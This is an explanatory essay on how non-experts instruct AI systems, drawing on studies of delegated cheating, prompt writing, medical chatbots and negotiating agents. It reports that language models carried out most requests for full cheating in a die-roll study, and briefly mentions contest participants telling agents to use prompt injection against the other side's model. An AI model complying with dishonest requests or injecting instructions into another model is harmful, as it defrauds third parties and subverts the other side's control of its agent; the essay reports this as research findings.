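Fixing the result afterwards has a drawback too. Subramonyam and colleagues point to research showing that people fixate on the first solution they see and make small improvements to it when they should be looking for a different one. Taylor's friend, for example, may spend ten minutes polishing a dull toast instead of asking for a new one. Subramonyam and colleagues suspect that the effect is stronger for people who began with only a vague idea of what they wanted, so saving effort at the start may harm them the most.

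### Vague on purpose

People sometimes leave a request open because they are happy to be surprised, but they may also do it because they want something they would not like to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested the second reason with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. They earned the most by reporting a six every time, whatever the die showed.

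Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine through one of three interfaces. A later experiment let participants write instructions in ordinary language. The table gives the approximate share who cheated, or asked the machine to cheat, at least a little.

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each roll | 5% |
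| By rules | State which number to report for each face of the die | 25% |
| By examples | Choose honest, partly inflated or fully inflated data to train the machine | 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 85% |
| In ordinary language | Write an instruction | 25% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and those who did cheated at very similar rates. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to see themselves as a cheat, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and claim not to have asked for anything dishonest.

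The 85% depends on a strict definition of honesty. Only the setting at the accuracy end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest, so a participant who moved it a single notch counted as a cheat. The main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead. The explanation is less certain than the pattern itself, because the researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and could not clearly interpret the answers.

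The result for ordinary language is the most relevant to chatbots and is more reassuring. Participants could be as vague as they liked, yet by their own account only about a quarter of their instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Independent human raters put the figure at 40%, perhaps because they noticed hints that the writers did not admit to. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". People may be more tempted by a dial marked "maximize profit" because it shows them a dishonest option that they would have to think of and write down themselves in a blank box.

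In this game, people asked for no more cheating from machines than from other people. But across this game and a similar one about taxes, language models carried out about 60% to 95% of the requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out about 25% to 40%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often. Still, a model that gets better at working out what users mean will also get better at recognizing this kind of hint.

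### Is there an intention to recover?

According to Jo and colleagues, most work on training models treats a user's intention as "latent but stable", meaning that it already exists and the model only has to find it. This assumption is reasonable for three of the four causes and fails only for the newsletters. The secretary knows that her colleague takes over on Monday, can recognise an urgent message, and knows what she hopes will happen to the complaint about her.

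In many everyday requests, unlike the newsletters, people already know what they want. Someone who asks for the number of lines in a file wants a particular number, and the secretary who typed "Anna Berg" meant Anna Bergman. Treating clear wants as unformed also causes problems, as cases in the Fantasia paper show. In one, a user pasted a paragraph about a girl practising football and asked for help improving it, and a model trained to ask questions responded by asking about the user's background and social life.

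Slovic's evidence is also limited here, because preference reversals are most likely when the options are close in value, as two well-matched bets are. The secretary would almost certainly not want pupils' health records opened, however the question was asked.

Most requests probably fall between these extremes. Ram and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions are usually partial, so a person can commit to an end and settle the details later. The secretary has committed to an inbox her colleague can take over but has not yet decided about the newsletters. Similarly, in the conversations Kim and colleagues analysed, users set the direction and many of the details emerged later. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of a goal a person has settled than whether they have a goal.

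People cannot accurately describe the parts of a goal that they have not yet decided. What the secretary would accept depends on which newsletters she sees and how the agent asks about them. More careful wording will not help until she decides, and whoever chooses the options helps make that decision.

Her approval on Monday morning is then weak evidence that the agent did well, since she might have been just as happy with a different result. It would be stronger evidence if she still approved after seeing the alternatives, or a month later, when she had had time to miss a newsletter or forget it existed. Until then, it is better for the agent to archive the newsletters than to unsubscribe from them, so that she can still change her mind.

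The same difficulty arises in asking the public how AI should behave. Someone who has never considered whether a chatbot should keep a teenager's secret from their parents may have no opinion before a survey asks for one, and the wording of the question will help create the opinion that gets recorded.

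## How well people without training instruct AI

Even someone who knows what she wants and is willing to say it can get a poor result. Suppose the school secretary's agent sorts her inbox badly. She may have worded the request poorly, writing "clear up" where "archive" would have worked. She may not have known which facts the job depended on, just as someone with a bad headache may not know to mention a stiff neck. Or the agent may have mishandled a good request.

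Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the wording is poor, the secretary can rephrase the request. If knowledge is missing, somebody has to supply the facts or ask for them. If the agent is at fault, its developer has to fix it, and nothing the secretary writes will reliably help. Researchers can tell these explanations apart with an experiment that changes one factor and holds the others fixed. In most studies of lay users, however, they watch people work and infer the cause from what went wrong.

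### Ten people and a tutorial chatbot

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, followed ten people as they tried to build a tutorial chatbot by writing instructions in plain English. Four were professional programmers, three were amateur programmers, and three had little or no programming experience. They used BotDesigner, a tool that ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT.

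Participants tried different prompts opportunistically, but they struggled to make steady progress towards one that worked reliably. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Qian Yang, one of the researchers, distinguishes ineffective prompts, which rarely work, from brittle ones, which work for some inputs and fail for others. It is a mistake to trust a prompt after a few good results, because a brittle one can produce those too. Yang warns against making the same mistake on a larger scale by deciding that ChatGPT can give medical advice because it gave three answers that sounded right.

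Participants also wrote to the model as they would to a person. They were polite, and they avoided repeating themselves even after the researchers told them that repetition helped. Saying "be succinct" three times made a short answer more likely, but participants felt it was rude.

This second finding is probably out of date. The models of the time needed repetition, but developers have since trained models to follow instructions written the way people normally write them. Users' habit of judging a prompt by a handful of results does not go away with a better model, although it may do less harm.

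People also bring habits from other software. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) studied 16 people who asked AI assistants for help with software. One participant thought that the assistant "works same as a search engine". Only two broke their task into steps and got the output they wanted. Some thought the advice on how to write prompts was unnecessary because they found it faster to keep adjusting their own prompts.

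### Beginners who could see the right answer

In open-ended work, bad instructions are hard to separate from bad judgment of the results, because someone who wrongly accepts a result stops revising. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment designed to avoid this problem. Each of 120 students who had taken one programming course was given eight problems of the kind the course had taught. For each problem, the student saw examples of what a small program should produce from given inputs, then described the program in English. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, wrote the program from the description, and the experiment's software tested it and showed the student the outcome. The student could then revise the description or give up.

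These students could see exactly what result they needed and learned at once whether they had got it, advantages that lay users usually lack. Even so, only 24% of their attempts produced working code, and they eventually solved 57% of the problems. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26. Students who had programmed outside the course did somewhat better.

When interviewers asked what had gone wrong, students mostly said the model did not understand them. Some felt they had described the program well and had no idea what else to try. Asked how the model worked, 46 students guessed that it picked out keywords, and some of them thought it looked up those keywords in a database of code. If that were true, students would fix a failed prompt by finding the right technical word.

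It was hard for students to learn otherwise by trial and error, because changes in Codex's output did not reliably reflect changes in their descriptions. Codex often wrote a different program when a student submitted the same description twice, and sometimes wrote the same faulty program after a student had changed the description. The latter happened in 70 of the 340 problems that students abandoned.

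### Missing words or missing information

One of the problems was to get the model to write a program that adds up a shopping bill with sales tax. A student told the model to multiply each price by its quantity, add the results and apply the tax. For a basket costing 14.43 with 7% tax, that gives 15.4401, but the example on the student's screen showed 15.44. On the second attempt the student added that the answer should have no more than two decimal places, and the program passed. The new prompt worked because it included a detail from the example that the model didn't have, not because the student's vocabulary had improved.

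Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested whether this case was typical. They took prompts that 80 students had written for similar problems and ran them on two newer models, both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, they replaced one technical term at a time, such as "integer" with "whole number" or the reverse. They then had the models write 200 programs from each version of the prompt and compared how many worked.

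Correcting the terms in students' prompts produced no reliable gains. Replacing a correct term with a wrong one sometimes did harm, mostly when the wrong word was the proper name for something else. Calling a list a "set" lowered success because a set is a different kind of collection in the programming language Python. Success also fell when a prompt asked a program to "print" a result, which puts it on the screen, instead of "return" it, which passes it on to other code. Students who used loose terms wrote worse prompts on average, but those prompts were failing for other reasons.

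To study those other reasons, experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a prompt for each problem needed. The shopping bill problem had eight, including the rounding. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The 40% overstates how well incomplete prompts work, because in some of them the student had typed in the expected answers, and in others the name of the program revealed the missing fact.

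Students whose prompts failed tended to change the wrong thing. Many revised the prompt only to get back a failure they had already seen. Students who fell into such a cycle eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who did not. Most edits inside a cycle only reworded facts already in the prompt, and over half of those rewordings left the level of detail unchanged. Of the 44 sequences of attempts that escaped a cycle, 33 did so when the student added a new fact or more detail about an existing one.

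The evidence about information is less direct than the evidence about wording, because Lucchetti and colleagues changed the wording but only observed which clues students included. A student who forgets to mention rounding may also write less clearly in general. This is less of a worry because a student who was stuck on a problem usually got unstuck by adding information.

The clues a prompt needs also depend on the model. A current model would probably round a sum of money without being asked.

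### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Programming students at selective American colleges do not represent the general public, and their practice programs can fail without harming anyone. The best evidence on a wider population comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

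Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might point to. In one scenario, a 20-year-old man develops a sudden, very severe headache during an evening at the cinema. The scenario also describes his general life and medical history, including that he is studying electrical engineering.

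Each participant read one or two scenarios, imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three groups consulted a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to see how well they did without a human in between.

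| Percentage of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| A relevant condition came up in the chat with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's answer named a relevant condition | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

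The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. People chose correctly about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* quotes Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, as saying that asking a language model about one's symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the advice in the trial was dangerous, but most people in the control group also chose the wrong course of action, so the trial does not show that asking a chatbot leads people to make worse decisions about where to go for help. More surprisingly, access to a model that named a relevant condition 95% of the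 time did not improve those decisions.

### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the scenario directly, and in 69% when a participant described it to them. Participants named one in their final answer in under 35% of cases. The drop was therefore larger when people used the model's replies than when they described the scenario to it.

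To find out what happened in the first step, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. In the other nine, the participant never did. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

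These participants had the relevant facts written in front of them, whereas a real patient would have to notice a symptom and remember when it started. But they lacked a doctor's sense of which facts mattered, much as the programming students lacked a sense of what information the model needed. Several asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which prompt the model to discuss stress when the patient needs to know what is wrong. Such a question is already clearly worded, so asking the participant to be clearer would not help.

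Users may also fail to notice that they have left anything out. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) studied 15 people who asked a chatbot about health scenarios. They use "metacognitive demand" to mean the work of monitoring one's own thinking during a task, and note that people often do not check their own understanding until they run into difficulty. When a chatbot answers an incomplete question fluently, users have no such difficulty to prompt them to check.

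The models also caused some of the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In another two, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Users cannot know which wording will get the right advice when small differences in phrasing produce opposite answers, so it makes little sense to blame their choice of words in such cases.

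In the second step, participants had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Part of the fall from 69% to under 35% therefore occurred because a shorter list has fewer chances of including a right answer. But participants' lists were only slightly more accurate than the models', so participants were not good at telling the right suggestions from the wrong ones. When Bean and colleagues asked people to justify their choices, one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

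The models alone chose the correct course of action in 56.3% of cases, which limited what better communication could have achieved. Even a participant who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would have been wrong more than four times in ten.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers commonly test models' medical knowledge with licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions on the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the approximate pass mark of 60%. Those scores had little relation to how well people did when using the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

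In a medical exam question, somebody who knows medicine has already chosen the findings that matter, put them in order and left out most of the rest. Many patients never reach that point by themselves, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage the "preformulation gap". In a normal consultation, the doctor closes this gap by interviewing the patient, testing the patient's own idea of the problem and turning the story into a description that can guide the next step. Patients have always been poor at specifying their own cases, and medicine has not required them to be good at it. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking anything further leaves patients to do work that the doctor used to do.

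Simulated users are cheap and always available, so researchers often use them in place of human participants. Bean and colleagues also ran 300 conversations in which one model played the patient and another gave advice. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

The simulated patients' scores also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. On scenarios where the simulated patients scored ten points higher for the course of action, humans scored only two to three points higher, rather than the roughly ten expected if the simulation were a good stand-in. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. The simulated patients also varied much less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients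 got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong.

The likely reason is that a language model told to act like a layperson still has its medical knowledge, which is much the same as that of the model it consults. The simulated patient can therefore tell which symptoms a doctor would want to hear about, mention them, and recognise the better suggestion when it gets one.

### Newer models and different conduct

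The trial ran from August to October 2024, and much better models have come out since. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but they leave open whether users would benefit or whether the gap between the model alone and the model with a user would grow. Better models could reduce some of the losses. A more consistent model would not give opposite advice to two people with the same symptoms, and one that explained which of its suggestions was most likely would make it easier for users to choose. No model can take account of a symptom the user never mentions, but it can ask about symptoms the user has left out.

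Some recent results suggest that the models' own judgment still needs work. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service had to judge how urgently patients needed care in 60 cases, each presented in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough, including in cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Clinicians wrote the cases, so unclear descriptions from lay users can't explain these errors.

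The size of such failures may depend on the format of the test questions, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues. If so, the 52% may partly reflect that format, and the figure for real conversations could be lower. It could also be higher, because real users leave things out and neither study included real users.

A large trial by Google researchers did use real people and a somewhat newer model, and it varied only the model's conduct. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. All of them talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash through the same app. For the control group, the model had only minimal instructions to answer health questions, avoid giving diagnoses and keep a summary. For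 the others, hidden instructions told it to work through a series of steps: gather the background, explain what was likely to happen at the visit, answer questions and help the patient list things to raise with the doctor.

Clinicians who did not know the study's design judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations they reviewed, compared with 50.6% of those in the control group. Among patients who answered a survey, 81.4% of the structured group felt confident about what to ask the doctor, compared with 67.1% of the control group. Because the users were similar and the model had the same knowledge in both groups, the difference probably came from how the model conducted the conversation.

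Tan and colleagues measured how well people prepared for a visit, not whether they could work out what was wrong with them, so their result does not overturn the Oxford one. Their sample was also selective. Fewer than one in seven of the 5,960 people they randomly assigned were included in the analysis, mostly because the rest never started a conversation or did not talk about health. The clinicians reviewed only completed conversations, and about 42% of patients' conversations stopped before completion. Patients' own ratings were not significantly related to the clinicians' ratings, so patients who felt well prepared were not necessarily well prepared by a clinician's standards.

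### Whether experts do better

If experts fail in the same way, these results reflect people in general, or the models, and reveal little about the public in particular. Evidence from doctors suggests that experts share at least part of the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with access to a language model solved diagnostic problems only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and the AI alone did better. Other trials have been more encouraging. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence that access to language models helps clinicians in realistic settings as "limited and mixed".

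Doctors know which findings matter, so they should lose less than lay people when they describe a case to a model. The studies of doctors suggest that they still often fail to make good use of the model's answers. This matches the second and larger loss in the Oxford trial, so that loss looks less like a special weakness of the public. Bean and colleagues had no group of doctors, however, so their trial can't directly compare doctors and lay people on the same scenarios and models.

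In programming, knowledge of the subject seems to help more. Language models speed up the work of professional programmers, but *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 32 beginners struggled even to understand the code a model had written for them. A professional can read a faulty program, see, for example, that it never rounds the total, and mention rounding in the next prompt. A beginner who sees only that the test failed has to guess why, and usually assumes the prompt was badly worded.

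Expertise in a subject does not guarantee skill at instructing a model. Four of the ten people in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* were professional programmers, yet the researchers reported the same general difficulty for the group as a whole. Practice in writing prompts does not seem to guarantee that skill either, since Yang and colleagues found needless requirements in the published prompts they examined.

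The trial by Tan and colleagues can also be read as a test of expert instructions. The two versions of the chatbot differed only in their hidden instructions. Any patient could have typed something similar, asking the model to take a history first and then help with a list of questions, but hardly anyone would think to do so. Specialists wrote the instructions once, and hundreds of people got better help without ever seeing them. This works for doctor's appointments because many patients need much the same preparation, but no specialist could have told the secretary's agent about her colleague.

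## Whether the skill can be learned, and who has it

The specialists who wrote the hidden instructions for the doctor's-appointment chatbot had an ability that most of its users lacked. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra call it machine fluency and define it as the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own objective. Fluency therefore depends on whether the agent does what the user wants, so a two-word request can be more fluent than a long, careful prompt.

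Education, subject knowledge and knowledge of how AI works may all contribute to machine fluency, but none guarantees it. The programming students were educated and the doctors knew their subject, yet both groups struggled. Someone who understands language models well enough to explain them and do well on a test of AI literacy may still forget to mention the health records, as the school secretary did. But she may write good instructions without knowing anything about AI if she has spent years briefing temporary staff.

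### Bargaining over a used car

Imas and colleagues gave every participant the same objective to see how much depends on who writes the instructions. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between left both better off, so the agents were in effect dividing $4,000. If they failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

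After seeing good and bad examples, each participant wrote one playbook for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. They could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting. Their bonus was the average of their two agents' gains, divided by 1,000. For example, a participant whose buyer's agent bought at $19,000 (a gain of $3,000) and whose seller's agent sold at $20,000 (a gain of $2,000) would earn $2.50.

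Results varied at least as much when agents bargained on people's instructions as when people bargained with one another directly, so the variation did not come only from the randomness in language models' responses. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 16.9% of the variation, although the agents had no information about who had written their instructions. The prompts explained 63%. Imas and colleagues measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, so the figure shows that the instructions mattered a great deal but not which parts of them affected the results. Personal characteristics explained much less, so they could not have been used to predict very well who would write good instructions.

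Some of this may be skill at bargaining rather than skill with machines, since a playbook can be good because its author knows how to haggle. But the two skills seem to differ, because some characteristics were associated with better results when people bargained for themselves and worse results when they wrote instructions, or the reverse.

Imas and colleagues also report that better models made "not much of a difference". This is not very surprising, because two agents running on a better model still have only $4,000 to divide, and both sides can gain only by reaching agreement more often.

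### Specification hazard

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one person, the principal, delegates a job to another. A common worry is that the person hired will slack off where the principal can't see it. A common remedy is to tie pay to results, as when an estate agent's commission rises with the sale price. A language model isn't paid, so the principal has to rely on words.

Imas and colleagues treat the prompt as a contract. Like other contracts, it is incomplete, because nobody can write instructions for every contingency. The difference is that the model fills the gaps according to an objective that the person writing the prompt cannot inspect. They call the resulting danger "specification hazard", meaning that the model may work towards something other than what the person wants because the instructions did not fully specify the objective.

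Suppose a buyer tells an agent to get the car "for a fair price" but wants the lowest price possible. The agent aims for the middle of the range and pays $20,000, when the seller would have taken $18,500. The vague wording has cost the buyer $1,500. The deal still looks fine, because the price is well below the dealer's and the agent followed the instruction as worded.

### What worked in a negotiation contest

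A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives some idea of what good bargaining instructions contain. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over a chair's price, a rental contract and an employment contract. A language model scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness and attention to one's own needs).

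Agents instructed to be warm did better overall, but only because they reached agreement more often. They earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Agents instructed to be dominant claimed more of the value in the deals they made, but their conversations ran longer and broke down more often. In the used-car example, an agent that gains $2,000 in 90% of its negotiations averages $1,800, while a tougher one that gains $2,500 in 65% of them averages $1,625. A user who saw only the successful deals would choose the tougher agent, even though it gains less on average.

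Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that "cold or ruthless" agents tended to perform worse. However, the researchers scored the warmth of the prompts people wrote rather than assigning people to write warm or cold ones, so the warmer prompts may also have been better in other ways.

Some strategies had no equivalent in negotiation between humans. Participants told their agents to reason step by step before replying, to conceal their strategy, or to use prompt injection, planting text in a message so that the other side's model treats it as an instruction. Machine fluency therefore seems to combine ordinary good sense about a task with some knowledge specific to language models. The participants came from LinkedIn and negotiation courses, so they probably had more of both than the general public.

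### A market where instructions hardly mattered

A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

The choice of model clearly affected prices. Opus sold the same item for $3.64 more on average than Haiku did, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents had not simply ignored their instructions. When one employee asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, his agent kept it up through every sale.

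Anthropic notes that the result is somewhat in tension with the car experiment. The two could be reconciled in a few ways. The MIT results suggest that toughness both helps and hurts, so its average effect could easily be near zero even if instructions matter. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. And models should matter more when the two sides use different ones. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which sellers with weaker agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents.

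Participants in the car experiment had to write their own prompts, whereas Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. An interview like this may make differences in fluency matter less, because people only have to answer questions.

### Does practice help?

If machine fluency is a skill, people who have used AI for longer should have more of it. In the March edition of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation.

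Part of that gap arose because longer-standing and newer users brought different tasks. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when the researchers also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country. Longer-standing users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude over a piece of work, and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction.

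Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The conversations showed whether a user seemed satisfied or kept complaining, but not whether the finished work served its purpose. If experienced users write requests that are easier to recognise as fulfilled, some of the gap could come from how Claude judged success rather than from users' skill.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Early adopters included many programmers, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before they could count as experienced. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 50%, and nobody improves. Newcomers then succeed 60% of the time on average. If two thirds of the weaker half give up within six months and none of the stronger half do, those who remain will succeed 65% of the time, a 5-point advantage due entirely to dropout.

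Such lopsided dropout is probably unusual, and Anthropic considers learning by doing a plausible explanation. But even if learning explains the whole gap, 4 points is a small gain from six months or more of practice.

### Forty minutes of teaching

Teaching can help faster, as long as it teaches the right thing. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 people with little experience of writing complex prompts to one of two lessons. Before and after the lesson, participants studied examples of a small application, such as a travel adviser that opens every answer with a short summary, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it.

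The control group watched a 20-minute video of the usual advice (be clear, give the model a persona, specify a format and include examples), then practised with ChatGPT. The other group practised only stating requirements. In one exercise, they saw a version of Tetris and described how it worked, while a tutor chatbot compared their description with an expert's list. If a learner left out the title, the tutor might ask what was on top of the board. If a learner wrote only that keys "move pieces", the software could produce a game in which pieces moved upwards. Because the software followed descriptions literally, learners could see what their words allowed before any harm came of it.

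| Average score out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Practised stating requirements | 21.9 | 40.9 |
| Usual advice and practice with ChatGPT | 24.8 | about 25.5 |

The score averages how many requirements the prompt stated correctly and how many intended features appeared when GPT-4o followed it. The trained group improved by 25.4 points on the first measure and 12.7 on the second. The second figure is a better guide to what users would gain, because the lesson directly drilled stating requirements. Most of the improvement came from leaving out fewer requirements. Missing requirements fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while wrong or ambiguous ones rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7.

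When participants could try out a prompt and change it, 8 of the 15 in the trained group also added or corrected requirements. In the control group, 13 of the 15 changed nothing or only the wording and grammar, much like the programming students who got stuck in cycles.

Ma and colleagues suspect that the control group learned so little because their prompts were too weak to learn from. When a prompt leaves out nearly everything it needs, the output is wrong in so many ways that the user can't tell what to fix. This is worse when the model also responds differently each time. One control-group participant began confident about communicating and ended up frustrated.

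The study was small, and participants were tested immediately after the lesson. Even the highest-scoring trained participant got only 63. More importantly, every exercise had an answer key, and learners had to notice requirements visible in the examples and write them down. No expert has a list of what the secretary wants from her inbox, so no tutor can tell her what she has missed. The lesson might still teach her to look for gaps, but Ma and colleagues did not test people on their own goals.

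### Better models and the people using them

Users may not need lessons if models improve quickly enough. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of a better model's benefit comes without any effort from the user. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator, and analysed data from 1,893 of them. Each person had at least ten tries, and the top fifth earned a bonus. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others used its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had.

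People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people using DALL-E 2, by about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out why, the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. The same prompts produced better pictures, which accounted for 51% of the gain. The rest came from people writing differently for DALL-E 3. Their prompts were 24% longer, and they were more likely to build on an earlier attempt than to start again. The longer prompts did not improve the pictures on DALL-E 2, which could not use the extra detail.

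These participants adapted by trial and error within 25 minutes, whereas Ma and colleagues' control group practised with ChatGPT and learned almost nothing. The likely reason for the difference is that these participants could see the target picture next to each attempt, so they knew what to add next, for example that the chair should be on the left.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with a feature that was then standard, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without the user's knowledge before the image model received it. The rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, because GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning. These users wanted one particular picture, so their own additions would have been more useful than GPT-4's, although the rewriting may have made the pictures from typical requests more attractive. It also made mistakes harder to learn from, since the image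 model did not receive the exact words users had typed.

Both models are long out of date, and today's systems would probably rewrite prompts more carefully. But Ma and colleagues saw a similar limit in text. A popular tool that expands and tidies prompts raised the control group's gain to 7.3 points, well short of the gain from training. The tool added common features that people had forgotten, such as a message for a tied game. It never added one unusual feature, crossing out the winning squares, to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it.

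### A vanishing skill or a new inequality

Imas and colleagues warn that machine fluency could become a new source of inequality as agents handle more of the economy's transactions. Others expect it to stop mattering because models will interpret anyone's requests correctly.

Jahani and colleagues offer a simple model that supports the first forecast. The quality of a result is Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the capacity of the AI model, s is the user's skill and x is the user's effort. Suppose users stop when the improvement from further effort falls to k per unit, the smallest improvement they consider worth the effort. The quality of their result is then 1 − k/(θs). If k = 0.1 and the AI model has a capacity of 0.5, a user with skill 0.4 gets a result of 0.50 and one with skill 0.8 gets 0.75. If the capacity doubles to 1, they get 0.75 and 0.875. Both results improve, and the gap between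 them halves. The experiment was consistent with this prediction, as the newer AI model helped weaker participants more.

The gap between weaker and stronger users shrinks because quality has a ceiling. Nobody can do better than a perfect copy, so the weaker user catches up as the stronger one approaches that limit. Much everyday work has a similar ceiling. Once the secretary's inbox is in good order, it hardly matters that somebody else could have described the job more elegantly.

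In bargaining, an agent with a slightly better strategy will still win money from one with a slightly worse strategy, even if all agents improve. The same is true of competing for a flat or a job, so the inequality forecast is most convincing for zero-sum dealings.

The formula also treats skill, effort and model capacity as substitutes, so more of one can make up for less of another. That suits a picture in plain view, but a better model cannot supply a fact that only the user has, such as what the head teacher said in the corridor. For this reason, Ma and colleagues argue that people will still need to state requirements however good models become. When they ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a more advanced model than GPT-4o, the benefit of the training rose from 19 points to 23, because the newer model carried out more of what people had asked for.

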